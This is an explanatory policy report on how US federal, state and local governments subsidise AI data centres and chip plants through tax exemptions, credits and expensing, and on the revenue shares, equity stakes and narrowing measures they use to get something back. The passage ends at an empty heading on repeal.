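# Tax incentives, revenue sharing and equity stakes as conditions for public support of AI infrastructure

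## What governments give and what they can ask in return

Governments help companies build the data centres and chip factories behind artificial intelligence by charging them less tax, paying part of their costs, and granting them land, permits and licences. In the United States this help comes from federal, state and local government, each under its own powers. In 2025 and 2026 officials increasingly asked for something back, such as a special tax, a negotiated yearly payment, a cut of sales or shares in the company. Goldman Sachs expected a few of the biggest American cloud and AI companies, the "hyperscalers", to spend $581 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*. Only part of that goes into data centres.

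### What the money buys

An AI data centre is a building or campus of specialised computers that train AI models and run them for users. Builders measure its size by the electric power its computers can draw. Quartz (2026) counted five campuses due to open during the year with a capacity of at least one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear power plant.

Estimates of the cost of building a gigawatt of data center capacity vary considerably. The brokerage Bernstein put it at about $35 billion, while the chip designer Nvidia had put it at $50–60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure was probably based on later, more expensive generations of chips. The manufacturer Foxconn put the cost for one such generation at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter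 at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

Most of this money goes on computers. Bernstein put the cost of one rack, a cabinet of servers, at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure around it. Foxconn's figures give computers a larger share. Its 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each come to about $32 billion, or roughly 70% of the total.

The computers are also the part that owners soon replace. The research group Epoch AI modelled a one-gigawatt site and found that it costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, once the purchase price of each asset is spread over its useful life. That figure depends heavily on how long the servers last, rising to about $13 billion if they last three years and falling to $7 billion if they last seven. Electricity matters much less, with Epoch AI's inputs implying a bill of about $0.6 billion a year, some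 7% of the total. Foxconn estimates a power bill twice as high, at $1.3 billion, but puts the yearly depreciation of the hardware at six times that amount.

Because of this cost structure, most state bargains centre on equipment taxes. In a state with a 6% sales tax, an operator that bought $20 billion of servers would owe $1.2 billion in tax, and a similar amount each time it replaced them.

Nvidia and many other companies only design chips and pay a manufacturer, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, to make them in plants called fabs. Over 90% of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, so the argument for subsidising fabs rests on national security as well as jobs. By November 2026 companies had announced more than 160 chip-related projects in 30 states, worth over $825 billion, according to 박 (2026), *관세로 압박하고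 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*, on the Korean news site iNews24. That averages about $5 billion a project, but the total includes suppliers' plants, and a leading-edge fab costs far more. As in a data centre, the machines in a fab generally cost more than the building, but fabs take longer to build. Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, notes that choosing a site, getting permits and building take years, whereas the AI company xAI aimed to bring its Memphis data centre to a gigawatt in twelve months.

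### Who gives what

The most common form of support is the state sales tax exemption, which lets data-centre operators buy servers and other equipment without paying sales or use tax. Use tax is the matching charge on goods bought in another state. The tax that the state would otherwise have collected is its forgone revenue. Miller (2026), in *State Responses to Data Center Growth*, a briefing for the National Conference of State Legislatures, counted 37 states with such an exemption in February 2026. Eleven of them also exempted the electricity that data centres use. Thirty-two states required a minimum investment, ranging from $5 million to $500 million. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that wants states to repeal these breaks, counts 40 states with some kind of subsidy.

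Cities and counties control zoning and, within the limits of state law, property tax. A property tax abatement reduces or cancels that tax for a period of years. Iowa and Montana passed statewide abatements, while Indiana and Mississippi authorised their cities and counties to negotiate tax breaks, according to Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains*. An abatement can be worth a great deal because many states also tax the equipment inside a building as property. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours broad taxes with few special rules, puts these equipment taxes at more than 20% of a data centre's total tax burden.

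The Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Benefits for Data Centers* notes that the federal tax code has no benefit reserved for data centres. General provisions still help them, mainly full expensing under section 168(k), which lets a business deduct the whole cost of qualifying equipment at once instead of over several years. At the federal corporate income tax rate of 21%, deducting $100 million of servers saves a company $21 million in tax either way, but expensing brings the saving forward. For a company whose cost of capital is 8% a year, taking the full deduction now would be worth about $2.9 million more than taking five equal yearly deductions starting immediately.

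Estimates of what Congress would gain by withdrawing expensing show the same pattern. Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026 to deny it to most AI data centres. Lautz and colleagues, who oppose the idea, estimate that this would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose money from 2034 onwards, because companies would then take the deductions they had been made to postpone. They put the ten-year total at $29.9 billion.

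Chip plants get much more per dollar invested. The advanced manufacturing investment credit, section 48D, cuts their tax bill by 35% of the qualified investment, so $100 million of qualified spending earns $35 million. In 2025, Congress raised the rate from 25% for property that enters service after that year, according to The Tax Adviser's *CHIPS Act final regs offer many taxpayer friendly provisions*. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §48D*, gives no credit to projects that begin construction after 31 December 2026. Two senators introduced a bill on 19 November 2026 to extend the deadline by five years, and in late November it was before the Senate Finance Committee. In the committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*, its leaders from both parties had already promised to work for an extension.

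Data centres themselves do not qualify for the CHIPS Act tax credit. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025), OpenAI asked the government in 2025 to extend the credit to AI data centres, servers and parts of the electricity grid. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, sees the credit as already subsidising data centres and wants Congress to let it expire.

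The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which created the credit, also provided $39 billion for grants and loans to manufacturers. ITIF's *US semiconductor manufacturing tax credits must be extended and broadened* (2025) argues that the credit matters even more than that money. But grants are better suited to bargaining, because each is a contract with one company and the Department of Commerce can write terms into it. Any company that meets the conditions of a tax credit can claim it without negotiating.

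Some support costs the treasury little or nothing. The federal government can offer land, as it did to the railroads in the 1860s, guarantee a company's loans, or speed up permits. On 1 December 2026 Congress sent the president a bill meant to make federal permitting faster, according to a technology trade association's announcement, *Final Passage of BAAJA is a Major Win for American Economic Competitiveness* (Washington, 2026). Only the federal government can issue export licences, which companies need to sell certain advanced chips abroad. It has let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell some chips to China in exchange for a portion of the revenue, so it can attach financial conditions to permissions as well as to grants.

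### What can come back

A government that asks for nothing else in return for its support still collects ordinary taxes. It can also levy special taxes, such as an excise tax on a particular good or activity (Virginia taxes data centres' electricity, for example) or a gross receipts tax, which applies to a company's sales with no deduction for its expenses. Local governments usually negotiate a payment in lieu of taxes, a yearly sum that replaces ordinary property tax. These payments generally raise much less than full taxation would, according to the AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives*.

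Other returns depend on how well the company does. Under a revenue share, the company pays the government a percentage of certain sales. Under upside sharing, a term in some grants, it pays the government part of any cash flow above an agreed forecast. An equity stake, such as the one the federal government took in Intel, gives the government shares in the company and a claim on its future profits. A warrant gives the government the right to buy shares later at a fixed price.

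| Form of return | When the government is paid | What risk it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tax | Each year, as the company earns profits, holds property or makes taxable purchases | Profits may be low, or deductions and credits may absorb them |
| Excise or gross receipts tax | From the start of operations, even if the company makes a loss | The tax may deter construction, or customers may end up bearing it |
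| Payment in lieu of taxes | On the dates in the contract | The sum may prove too small, or the company may close or reopen the deal |
| Revenue share | When the company makes the sales | Sales may be small or stop |
| Upside sharing | Only after cash flow passes the forecast | A generous forecast may mean that no payment ever falls due |
| Shares | When the company pays dividends or the government sells | The shares may lose some or all of their value |
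| Warrants | When the government buys at the fixed price and sells for more | The market price may never rise above the fixed price |

A clawback protects the government by making a company repay support if it breaks its commitments, but it brings in nothing from a successful project. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* calls for automatic clawbacks on every kind of federal help, including faster permits, with compliance checked against independent records rather than the company's own claims. Governments can also ask for non-financial returns. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) recommends that publicly financed computing be open to all customers on fair terms.

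### Economic rent

Whether a levy drives investment away depends largely on which part of the profit it takes. Economic rent is profit beyond what was needed to make the investment worthwhile. Suppose a company can build a $10 billion data centre at one or both of two sites, and each must earn $1 billion a year to justify the investment. The better site would earn $1.5 billion a year, including $500 million of rent, and the weaker one would earn $1.1 billion, including $100 million of rent.

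If the government takes 40% of the rent, it collects $200 million a year from the better site and $40 million from the weaker one. Both sites still earn more than $1 billion, so the company builds both. If the government instead charges each site a flat $200 million, perhaps through a tax on electricity, the company still builds the better site. But the weaker one would earn only $900 million after the charge, so the company does not build it, and the government collects $200 million a year instead of $240 million.

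Gross receipts taxes have the same weakness. A 4% tax on sales takes 40% of the profit of a company with a 10% profit margin, and twice the profit of one with a 2% margin. Lautz and colleagues use this arithmetic to argue against Senator Ron Wyden's proposal to tax data centres' receipts at a rate in the "low single digits".

Taking rent is harder in practice than in the example. Officials do not know what return a company needs, and the company has an incentive to overstate it. Some rent can also be earned elsewhere. If the company could earn the better site's $1.5 billion just as easily in a neighbouring state with no levy, even a charge that took only rent would send the project there. This problem is smaller for a state levy than for a county levy, and smaller still for a federal one.

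It also matters who ends up bearing a tax (its incidence), which may not be the operator that pays it to the government. The operator may pass the tax on to its customers, or offer less for land because of it.

### Do ordinary taxes already take the public's share?

Supporters of special terms argue that the public helps create the gains and bears part of the risk, so it should share in the reward. The Brookings commentary cites the nineteenth-century railroads as a warning. Congress gave them land and long-term loans. The railroads' arrival raised the land's value, and the companies kept the profit while charging small towns whatever they could. Congress did not create a regulator until 1887. On this view, governments should set terms before giving support, while they still have something the company wants.

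The opposing case is that ordinary taxes already give the public its share, and its strongest version relies on full expensing. Erica York of the Tax Foundation argues that deducting an investment's full cost immediately removes the tax on projects that only just earn the return a company needs, while still taxing "supernormal returns", or rent. She is right, as an example shows. Suppose a company that needs a 10% return invests $100 and deducts it at once, saving $21 in tax. If the project pays $110 a year later, the tax is $23.10. At a 10% return, the earlier $21 saving is also worth $23.10 by then, so the net tax is zero. If the project pays $130 instead, the tax is $27.30, which leaves the government $4.20 ahead, or 21% of the $20 of rent. In effect, the Treasury puts up 21% of the cost and takes 21% of the proceeds, much like a shareholder without a vote. Lautz and colleagues add that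 a special levy on top complicates the tax code and may push investment abroad.

That result holds only if the government contributes to the cost at the same rate as it taxes the proceeds. Under section 48D it pays at least 35% of a chip plant's qualified cost but taxes the profits at 21%, so the argument is much weaker for fabs than for data centres. Other credits have a similar effect. Gioino (2026) reports in *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%* that seven senators wrote to Meta in October 2026 about the federal research credit, which had cut its income tax by $6.6 billion over three years. They asked how much of that came from data-centre equipment. Meta says the facilities involve real experimentation.

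Meta's overall tax rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The company reported an effective rate of 2% for the first nine months of 2026, compared with the statutory 21%, but most of the gap came from a one-off benefit of $8 billion that partly reversed a larger charge the year before. Without that benefit, the rate would have been about 17%.

The warning about lost investment also needs some care, because in the Tax Foundation's own model Warner's proposal would shrink the American economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. That is a small loss for the country, though the effect on data centres could still be large.

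The two sides disagree on what counts as support. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, says business equipment should never be subject to sales tax, so exempting servers is normal treatment, not a subsidy. The principle is sound, since a tax on equipment feeds into prices that may then be taxed again. But it applies to all business equipment, so it is a weak defence of exemptions that a state reserves for data centres above a minimum size. Even a true subsidy may attract little new investment, depending on the but-for share, the fraction of subsidised investment that would not have come without it.

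The answer may also differ by level of government. A state that exempts $20 billion of servers from sales tax gives up its own revenue, while the federal government collects the federal corporate tax on the resulting profits. A county that abates property tax is in the same position, and it has to get what it wants from the project through the remaining local taxes or the terms of the deal.

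## Working out what a tax exemption costs and what it changes

Before asking for something in return for a sales tax exemption, a state should find out what the exemption costs and how much investment depends on it. Several states have badly underestimated the cost. Estimates of the share of investment that depends on the exemption range from about a quarter to nine-tenths.

### Forgone revenue and why the forecasts failed

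A tax department estimates forgone revenue by multiplying the value of exempt purchases by the tax rate. For past years, this mostly requires good records. Virginia's data-centre operators reported $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software in fiscal 2025, and a tax saving of $1.94 billion, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Neither the department nor the state's development agency checked these numbers. Brookings puts the cost that year at $1.6 billion. According to *Plan of Record*, a research outline from the American Institute for Economic Research, the Brookings figure covers only state tax, while the $1.94 billion also includes local sales tax.

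Forecasting the cost is much harder. In 2024, Ohio's tax department projected from past years that the exemption would cost the state $136 million in fiscal 2025, according to Fortune (2026). News 5 Cleveland reported that the cost in 2025 was almost $1.57 billion, nearly 12 times as much. Local governments gave up another $446 million, according to Signal Akron. The periods may not match exactly because Ohio's fiscal year ends in June, but the exemption had already cost the state $554.9 million in 2024, about four times the forecast.

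The department had underestimated how much companies would buy. At Ohio's 5.75% rate, its forecast corresponded to about $2.4 billion of exempt purchases, and the actual cost to at least $27 billion. In 2026 a state official wrote that costs could rise much further "given the uncapped nature of the tax exemption", according to Signal Ohio. The exemption can also cover a gas power plant that a data centre builds for itself, Signal Akron reported.

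AI servers have made this open-ended exemption far more expensive. At Foxconn's prices, the computers for a one-gigawatt campus cost about $32 billion. Ohio would forgo more than $1.8 billion in tax on that campus, more than the exemption cost the state in all of 2025.

Exemptions often cover replacement computers too, and Virginia's officials assume operators replace their computers every five years. In Texas, where the state rate is 6.25%, a large data centre can keep its exemption for up to 20 years. If the same campus bought its computers four times in that period, at unchanged prices, Texas would forgo about $8 billion.

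When Texas legislators created the exemption in 2013 and expanded it in 2015, official analyses projected "no significant fiscal impact", according to Warner and Thornton (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight. The exemption cost $5.4 million in 2015. In fiscal 2025 it cost a little over $1 billion, compared with an earlier estimate of $130 million, according to EnergyCapital.

The state's latest forecasts are probably too low as well. In 2025 the comptroller, who collects Texas's taxes, forecast a cost of $3.2 billion over two years. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by July 2026 the comptroller's office had approved 59 more data centres that year and expected to approve about ten more a month. The comptroller's chief revenue estimator told senators that the next estimate would be "significantly higher". The Texas Senate Committee on Finance's *Minutes* (2026) record a projection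 of $3.3 billion for the 2028–29 two-year budget period, which looks low for the same reason.

Texas also exempts data centres' electricity from tax, but this saves them less than the exemption for servers. Based on estimates from Epoch AI and Foxconn, a gigawatt campus would save roughly $40–80 million a year in tax on its electricity, compared with about $400 million a year on its computers if it replaced them every five years.

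A government may recover some of the forgone revenue. Texas gives companies five years to meet their investment and job commitments but lets them use the exemption immediately. The comptroller's office had audited only 20 of 138 qualified data centres by July 2026. It found six in breach, and their owners must repay the tax.

A better forecast would start from the projects officials have already approved. For each project, officials can multiply the planned power capacity by the current price of computers per megawatt, add the cost of replacements, and apply the tax rate. Companies will not build everything they have planned, so the forecast should be a range.

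### How much investment depends on the exemption

A state that ended its exemption would collect less than the forgone revenue, because some of the purchases would then happen elsewhere. How much less depends on the but-for share.

The most influential estimate of the but-for share, "up to 90 percent", comes from *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), a report by Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC. JLARC's consultants calculated that the exemption saved the data centres that used it an amount equal to 21% of their operating costs over 20 years. They converted that figure into a but-for share, meaning the share of activity the exemption probably caused, using a scale developed by Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute.

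JLARC warned that this calculation considered only cost. That is a serious omission in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, where fibre networks, customers and skilled workers would attract some companies even without the exemption. Others have since used the 90% figure less carefully, including the Virginia Department of Taxation, which still assumes it, and researchers in Georgia, who borrowed it for a 2022 study. The same number appears in JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), but there it is the proportion of the industry that uses the exemption, which may include companies that didn't need it.

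Bartik's own review of the research gives much lower figures for ordinary incentives. He examined 34 estimates and concluded that a typical incentive changes between 2% and 25% of location decisions, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?* Many of the studies overestimate the but-for share, as Bartik also warned in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018). JLARC's higher estimate is still consistent with his review, because exempting servers saves a company far more, relative to its costs, than a typical incentive does. But JLARC was applying his scale to an unusually large incentive, where there is less experience to support it.

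More recent research has tried to measure the share from what companies actually did. In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, written for Georgia's state auditors, Justice and Shepherd (2025) estimated that 30% of Georgia's data-centre activity depended on the exemption. They used a fixed-effects regression, which compares each state with itself over time so that permanent advantages such as location do not distort the result, and adjusted for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. In *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*, Justice and Shepherd (2025) reported that a similar model for Minnesota put the share at 50% in 2013 and 24% in 2024.

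This is better evidence than the 90% figure, but it also has problems. The researchers in the Georgia study had no direct count of data-centre jobs in each state, so they estimated the number from floor space, using a ratio from Georgia companies' applications. A hall of AI servers therefore counts the same as an older hall of equal size, even though its equipment may cost many times more. The method also cannot fully separate the effect of an exemption from other changes at about the same time. For instance, if a state passed an exemption just as companies were becoming interested in locating there, the exemption would look more effective than it was.

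### Jobs per dollar

Estimates of jobs per dollar also depend on the but-for share, so they are comparable only if they use the same one. JLARC assumed a share of 90% and estimated that each $1 million of exemption supported 155 jobs, including construction workers, suppliers' staff and jobs that depend on these workers' spending. At 30%, it would be about 52 jobs. Justice and Shepherd's figures for Georgia in 2025 imply about 21 jobs per $1 million at 30%, mostly in construction. Justice and Shepherd estimate that the state would support 22 jobs per $1 million if it collected the money and spent it on public services.

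Permanent jobs at the data centres themselves cost much more. JLARC calculated that each data-centre job cost $223,125, compared with $4,189 for the average Virginia incentive. Virginia's operators reported 1,610 new jobs in fiscal 2025, or one for every $1.2 million of tax they saved. If only 30% of those jobs depended on the exemption, each job that depended on it cost about $4 million. This is a rough measure, since part of the saving was for replacement equipment at sites that already had staff.

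The wider economic return also depends on continued building. Justice and Shepherd estimate that Georgia's economy gains $2.86 for each dollar of tax forgone between 2018 and 2030, compared with $1.32 for each dollar of public spending. In Minnesota, where construction slowed, they estimate a gain of $0.98 from the exemption and $1.19 from public spending. By their estimates, Minnesota collected no extra tax from construction between 2022 and 2024 but still gave up $69–98 million a year because existing data centres kept using the exemption.

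Studies disagree about whether data centres create many local jobs. *A Data Center Study* (2025), from Ball State University's Center for Business and Economic Research, found almost no local economic effects in Texas, with one possible exception. According to AIER's summary, a Brookings study found that a county's first large data centre raised private employment by 4–5%. Either result would still need adjusting for the but-for share, because a data centre that would have come anyway brings its jobs without the exemption.

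### The break-even test

To see whether an exemption pays for itself, let E be the tax forgone on each project and R the other revenue each project brings, after deducting the cost of public services. Let b be the but-for share. With the exemption, the state collects R from every project. Without it, only a fraction 1 − b of the projects come, but each of them pays E + R. The exemption therefore leaves the state better off only if

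R > (1 − b)(E + R), or equivalently b > E/(E + R).

Suppose E is $60 million and R is $20 million. The state gains money from the exemption only if the but-for share is above 60/80, or 75%. If ten projects come with the exemption, the state collects $200 million from them. At a but-for share of 50%, five would have come without the exemption and paid $400 million in total, so the state loses $200 million by offering it. At 90%, only one would have come and paid $80 million, so the state gains $120 million. If R is zero, because services cost as much as the project brings in, the state can never gain money from the exemption.

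Official studies often do this calculation differently. For 2025, Justice and Shepherd subtract all $474 million of Georgia's forgone revenue from the $42 million in extra tax that they attribute to the exemption, giving a loss of $433 million. But they also estimate that 30% of the exempt purchases would not have happened in Georgia without the exemption, so the state could not have taxed them. Excluding those purchases from the forgone revenue cuts the loss to about $290 million.

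JLARC's figures change even more. It reported that Virginia got back 72 cents for each dollar of tax it gave up, an average loss of $14.5 million a year. If 90% of the activity depended on the exemption, the state was about $32 million a year better off. The Virginia Department of Taxation does estimate what the state would collect without the exemption, but it compares that estimate with actual revenue minus the exempted tax, as though the state had paid that money out. On the department's own assumptions, the gain from two years of investment is about $4.5 billion, not the $1.3 billion it reports.

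The table applies the break-even test to the same studies. R is the revenue each study would show if every project depended on the exemption.

| State and revenue counted | E | R | Break-even but-for share | Share the study used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, state only, yearly average for 2010–17 | $52 million | $42 million | 55% | 90% |
| Virginia, state and local, investment in 2024–25 | $3.2 billion | $5.3 billion | 38% | 90% |
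| Georgia, state only, 2025 | $474 million | $138 million | 77% | 30% |
| Minnesota, state only, 2024 | $69 million | $61 million | 53% | 24% |

All four exemptions would pay for themselves at a but-for share of 90%, and none would at 30%. This share therefore matters more than anything else in these studies, and a state that lacks good evidence of its own share should test its exemption at both figures.

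The break-even shares in the table are also too low, because these revenue figures leave out the cost of public services. Virginia's 38% is especially favorable to the exemption because it depends on local property tax and on the department's model, which treats existing jobs as at risk without the exemption. If we count only the state's own money in fiscal 2025, about $1.6 billion forgone and $1 billion gained, the break-even share is 62%.

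Industry studies often avoid the problem by crediting the exemption with all of the industry's tax revenue. A study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce found that tax breaks for data centres returned $2.10 in state and local tax for every dollar forgone, according to Justice and Shepherd's summary. That figure includes revenue from projects that would have come anyway. Even at that ratio, the tax breaks pay for themselves only if more than 32% of the projects would not have come without them.

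The test assumes all projects are alike and counts only public money. A state may decide that jobs or other benefits are worth a loss, but it should know how large the loss is. It can also offer a partial exemption. JLARC recommended studying whether Virginia could offer a smaller exemption without slowing the industry's growth.

### Moving a project or creating one

The industry says that exemptions decide where companies build. Every company representative JLARC interviewed said that Virginia's exemption was the deciding factor when sites had similar costs. *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak 2026), written for the National Taxpayers Union, argues that Virginia was losing projects to North Carolina and other states in the late 2000s despite its excellent fibre network, and that it recovered after creating an exemption. Signal Ohio reports that the chamber's researchers predicted repeal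 in Ohio would reduce total tax collections by $500 million over five years as projects went elsewhere.

Companies have an interest in saying they need the money, and Virginia's recovery coincided with the growth of cloud computing. The evidence from Georgia is mixed. The developer Switch lobbied for the state's 2018 exemption and built a campus near Atlanta right after it passed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026). But Prologis, which plans a $17 billion campus in the same region, said it chose the site "primarily because of its proximity to existing power infrastructure".

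The order in which companies weigh these factors when choosing a site helps explain the mixed evidence. According to Justice and Shepherd's review of earlier research, companies first rule out places prone to natural disasters, then look for power and fibre, and usually consider tax breaks only once they have a shortlist. An exemption can therefore settle a company's choice between two states that both have power, but do little for a state that has none.

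When a state wins a project from another shortlisted state, the two states together gain nothing new. Suppose companies will build ten data centres in two neighbouring states, whatever those states do about tax. Without an exemption, each data centre would pay $60 million in sales tax and bring in $90 million of other revenue. If neither state offers an exemption, each gets five projects and collects $750 million. If one state creates an exemption and attracts nine projects, it collects $810 million and its neighbour only $150 million. If the neighbour then copies the exemption and the projects split evenly again, each state collects $450 million. Neither state can then repeal its exemption alone without falling to one project and $150 million.

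At that point, four of the five projects in each state depend on its exemption, a but-for share of 80%. Yet the two exemptions together have attracted no additional projects. A high but-for share may therefore show only that neighbouring states have exemptions too.

This also makes the fall in Minnesota's but-for share harder to explain. Justice and Shepherd suggest that exemptions lose their effect as neighbouring states copy them. In the example, copying cancels the first state's gain but raises its but-for share from 44% to 80%, because repeal would now put that state at a disadvantage. The fall in Minnesota may have more to do with other influences on location, such as the growing importance of available power.

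States have competed in much this way. In 2009, while Apple was considering North Carolina and Virginia, North Carolina passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million to the company over three decades. Apple chose North Carolina. Virginia broadened its own exemption the next year, partly to compete. By 2019 JLARC counted 28 states with some form of sales tax exemption for data centres, and by February 2026 there were 37. A third of states also lowered their eligibility requirements between 2012 and 2016, according to research that Justice and Shepherd cite.

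None of the state estimates measures how many data centres would not be built anywhere if every state ended its exemption. The number is probably much smaller than the state but-for shares suggest. Foxconn's figures put computers at about 70% of a campus's cost, so a 6% sales tax on them in every state would raise the total cost by about 4%. That increase might stop some marginal projects or send them abroad, but most companies could not avoid the tax by moving to another state.

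In 2026 about two dozen of the 38 states with data-centre tax incentives were considering cutting them back, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026). If a state's neighbours cut their incentives, it can repeal its own exemption with less risk of losing projects to them.

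## Narrowing, suspending or ending an exemption

Instead of repealing an exemption it finds too expensive, a legislature can demand larger investments, attach environmental conditions, limit how many exemptions it grants, set an end date, tax replacement equipment or turn away new applicants. By February 2026, legislators in 14 states had proposed at least 27 bills to end data-centre incentives or tighten their terms, according to Bloomberg Tax's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* (2026). The revenue each measure raises depends mainly on whether it applies to companies that already hold an exemption.

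### Tighter conditions

The mildest change is to raise the minimum investment or number of jobs. In August 2025, Florida raised the minimum computing load for its exemption from 15 to 100 megawatts, according to Walczak. At Foxconn's prices, a 50-megawatt AI data centre needs about $1.6 billion of computers, so at a 6% tax rate it would owe about $96 million if it were still built there. But the largest projects, which cost the state most, keep their exemption. A small company can also keep it by renting space in a big building, since Florida lets several tenants reach 100 megawatts together if each has at least 1 megawatt.

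Job requirements are often too low to exclude a large project. Current Ohio law, as reproduced in the Ohio General Assembly's *S. B. No. 374*, requires an annual payroll of $1.5 million at the site, equivalent to 15 people at $100,000 each. The law also lets officials approve an exemption only if it is "a major factor" in the company's decision to go ahead. This is nominally a but-for test, but applicants have an incentive to claim they meet it.

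Energy conditions, by contrast, save the state money only if a company fails them or decides they aren't worth meeting. Walczak reports that a data centre in Illinois must be carbon neutral or earn a green building certificate, so a company that can't get clean power can certify the building instead. In Minnesota, a large data centre that stops meeting the sustainability standards has to repay the tax.

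Conditions on an exemption also bind only the companies that want it. A state concerned about electricity prices or water can regulate every data centre directly, as Ohio's House Bill 646 would have done for water use.

### Caps and end dates

A yearly cap limits the state's cost only if it caps the dollar value of the exemptions. Washington State lets its Department of Revenue approve up to six exemptions a year for data centres in its most populous counties, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management's *Multiple Agency Fiscal Note Summary* (2026). The department expected to issue only one in the two years from July 2026, so the cap had no effect. The cap also doesn't limit how much each company buys, so a one-gigawatt campus with $32 billion of computers would save about $2 billion in state tax under a single exemption.

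A cap of, say, $100 million a year would give the state certainty. Companies would then race to apply, and one campus could use up the whole amount. Legislators would have to decide whether to divide it, perhaps by limiting each company's portion, and whether to treat a company and its subsidiaries as one applicant.

An end date can mean either the last day to obtain an exemption or the last day to use one. Michigan has both for data centres that serve a single company. It will issue no new certificates after 2029, but existing holders can keep theirs until 2050, Walczak reports. An operator that replaces its computers every five years could therefore buy about four more generations tax-free after the programme closes to new applicants. An early date for new certificates also encourages companies to apply before they have firm plans. An end date that applies to all purchases is harder to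 get around, because servers lose value quickly and stockpiling them is expensive, though companies can still lobby for an extension.

### Taxing replacement equipment

Washington State's Senate Bill 6231, which took effect on 1 July 2026, applies the state's 6.5% sales tax, plus local tax, to data centre servers that replace older ones. New data centres still get their first set of servers tax-free. The bill also ended the exemption for rural data centres that had qualified by refurbishing an existing building, including those that already held certificates, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6231* (2026).

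The change affects about 60 taxpayers. The Washington Office of Financial Management expects it to raise $63.1 million for the state and $20.2 million for local governments in its first fiscal year. The office's *Notice of House Passage for Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6231* shows the state's yearly gain rising to $90.3 million by 2035. The fiscal note lists no assumption that companies will buy less or leave, so these forecasts may be too high. They could also be far too low if operators replace ordinary servers with AI servers, as Ohio's experience suggests.

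Replacement servers were an obvious target because they accounted for about 70% of the tax that data centres reported saving. A 6.5% tax is also less likely to drive away an operator that already has a building, a power connection and staff than one still choosing a site. But the measure is a large cut for new projects too, because companies choosing sites will now expect to pay the tax on replacements, although they pay nothing extra at first. If a campus buys equal amounts of equipment at the start and after five, ten and fifteen years, taxing the replacements removes about 59% of the exemption's value to a company that discounts future savings at 8% a year.

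The law closes two ways around it. It ends refurbishment certificates, which would have let operators renovate an old building and claim the exemption again. The fiscal note assumed that rural data centres whose server exemptions had run out would have done this. The law also excludes servers in movable or prefabricated units, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Washington Removes Tax Exemption for Data Center Equipment Replacement* (2026), so a company cannot qualify by putting them in a container beside an old building. A company can still put its newest servers in a new data centre, which does qualify, and leave the old ones running. The department expected to issue only four certificates for new data centres by mid-2031, so it evidently did not expect this to happen often.

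### Pausing new exemptions

Ohio, Arizona and Illinois stopped granting new exemptions in 2026. A state can impose a pause quickly, and the governors of Ohio and Illinois did so without waiting for their legislatures. However, a pause saves nothing on existing projects, and a company that expects it to be short can build now and delay buying servers.

In 2025, Ohio Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the legislature's attempt to end the exemption, according to News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers*. In May 2026 he told the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, which grants exemptions, to stop considering new requests while a legislative committee studied the industry. The last projects it had approved received a 50% exemption for ten years, Walczak reports. DeWine said in August that the pause would last until he left office, according to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026). His term ends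 in January 2027, and his successor, Amy Acton, will have to decide whether to continue the pause.

Ohio's legislators have not agreed on what should follow the pause on exemptions for new applicants. House Bill 646 would have offered new data centres an exemption of 50%, or up to 75% if they built on former industrial land or met a condition on power generation, according to WYSU's *Ohio lawmakers introduce, may advance data center bill within 48 hours* (2026). The bill stalled in June because House members objected to extending the exemption at all. It would have given new applicants more than they get during the pause, when they receive no exemption.

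Senate Bill 374 would allow no new agreements from 1 October 2027. Donaldson (2026) reports in *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers* that the bill had its first committee hearing in November 2026, with only weeks of the legislative session left. If it passed and Acton lifted the pause on taking office, companies would have more than eight months to sign new agreements. After the deadline, a company could still join an existing agreement and receive its benefits. Legislators who want to stop new exemptions would need to remove that provision and choose an earlier date.

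Arizona's state budget, which Governor Katie Hobbs signed in June, freezes the exemption through 2029, according to *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026). The state was already due to stop approving exemptions at the end of 2033, so companies would have about four years to apply after the freeze ends.

Illinois stopped processing new agreements on 1 July. Governor JB Pritzker had announced the halt on 5 June, after the legislature failed to act, so companies had almost four weeks to finish their applications. In *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*, the law firm Venable suggested that its clients look for ways to complete pending agreements before any cut-off date. A state that wants to avoid a rush can follow Ohio, where DeWine's announcement left the authority only one pending request to consider, at a meeting five days later.

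### Repeal

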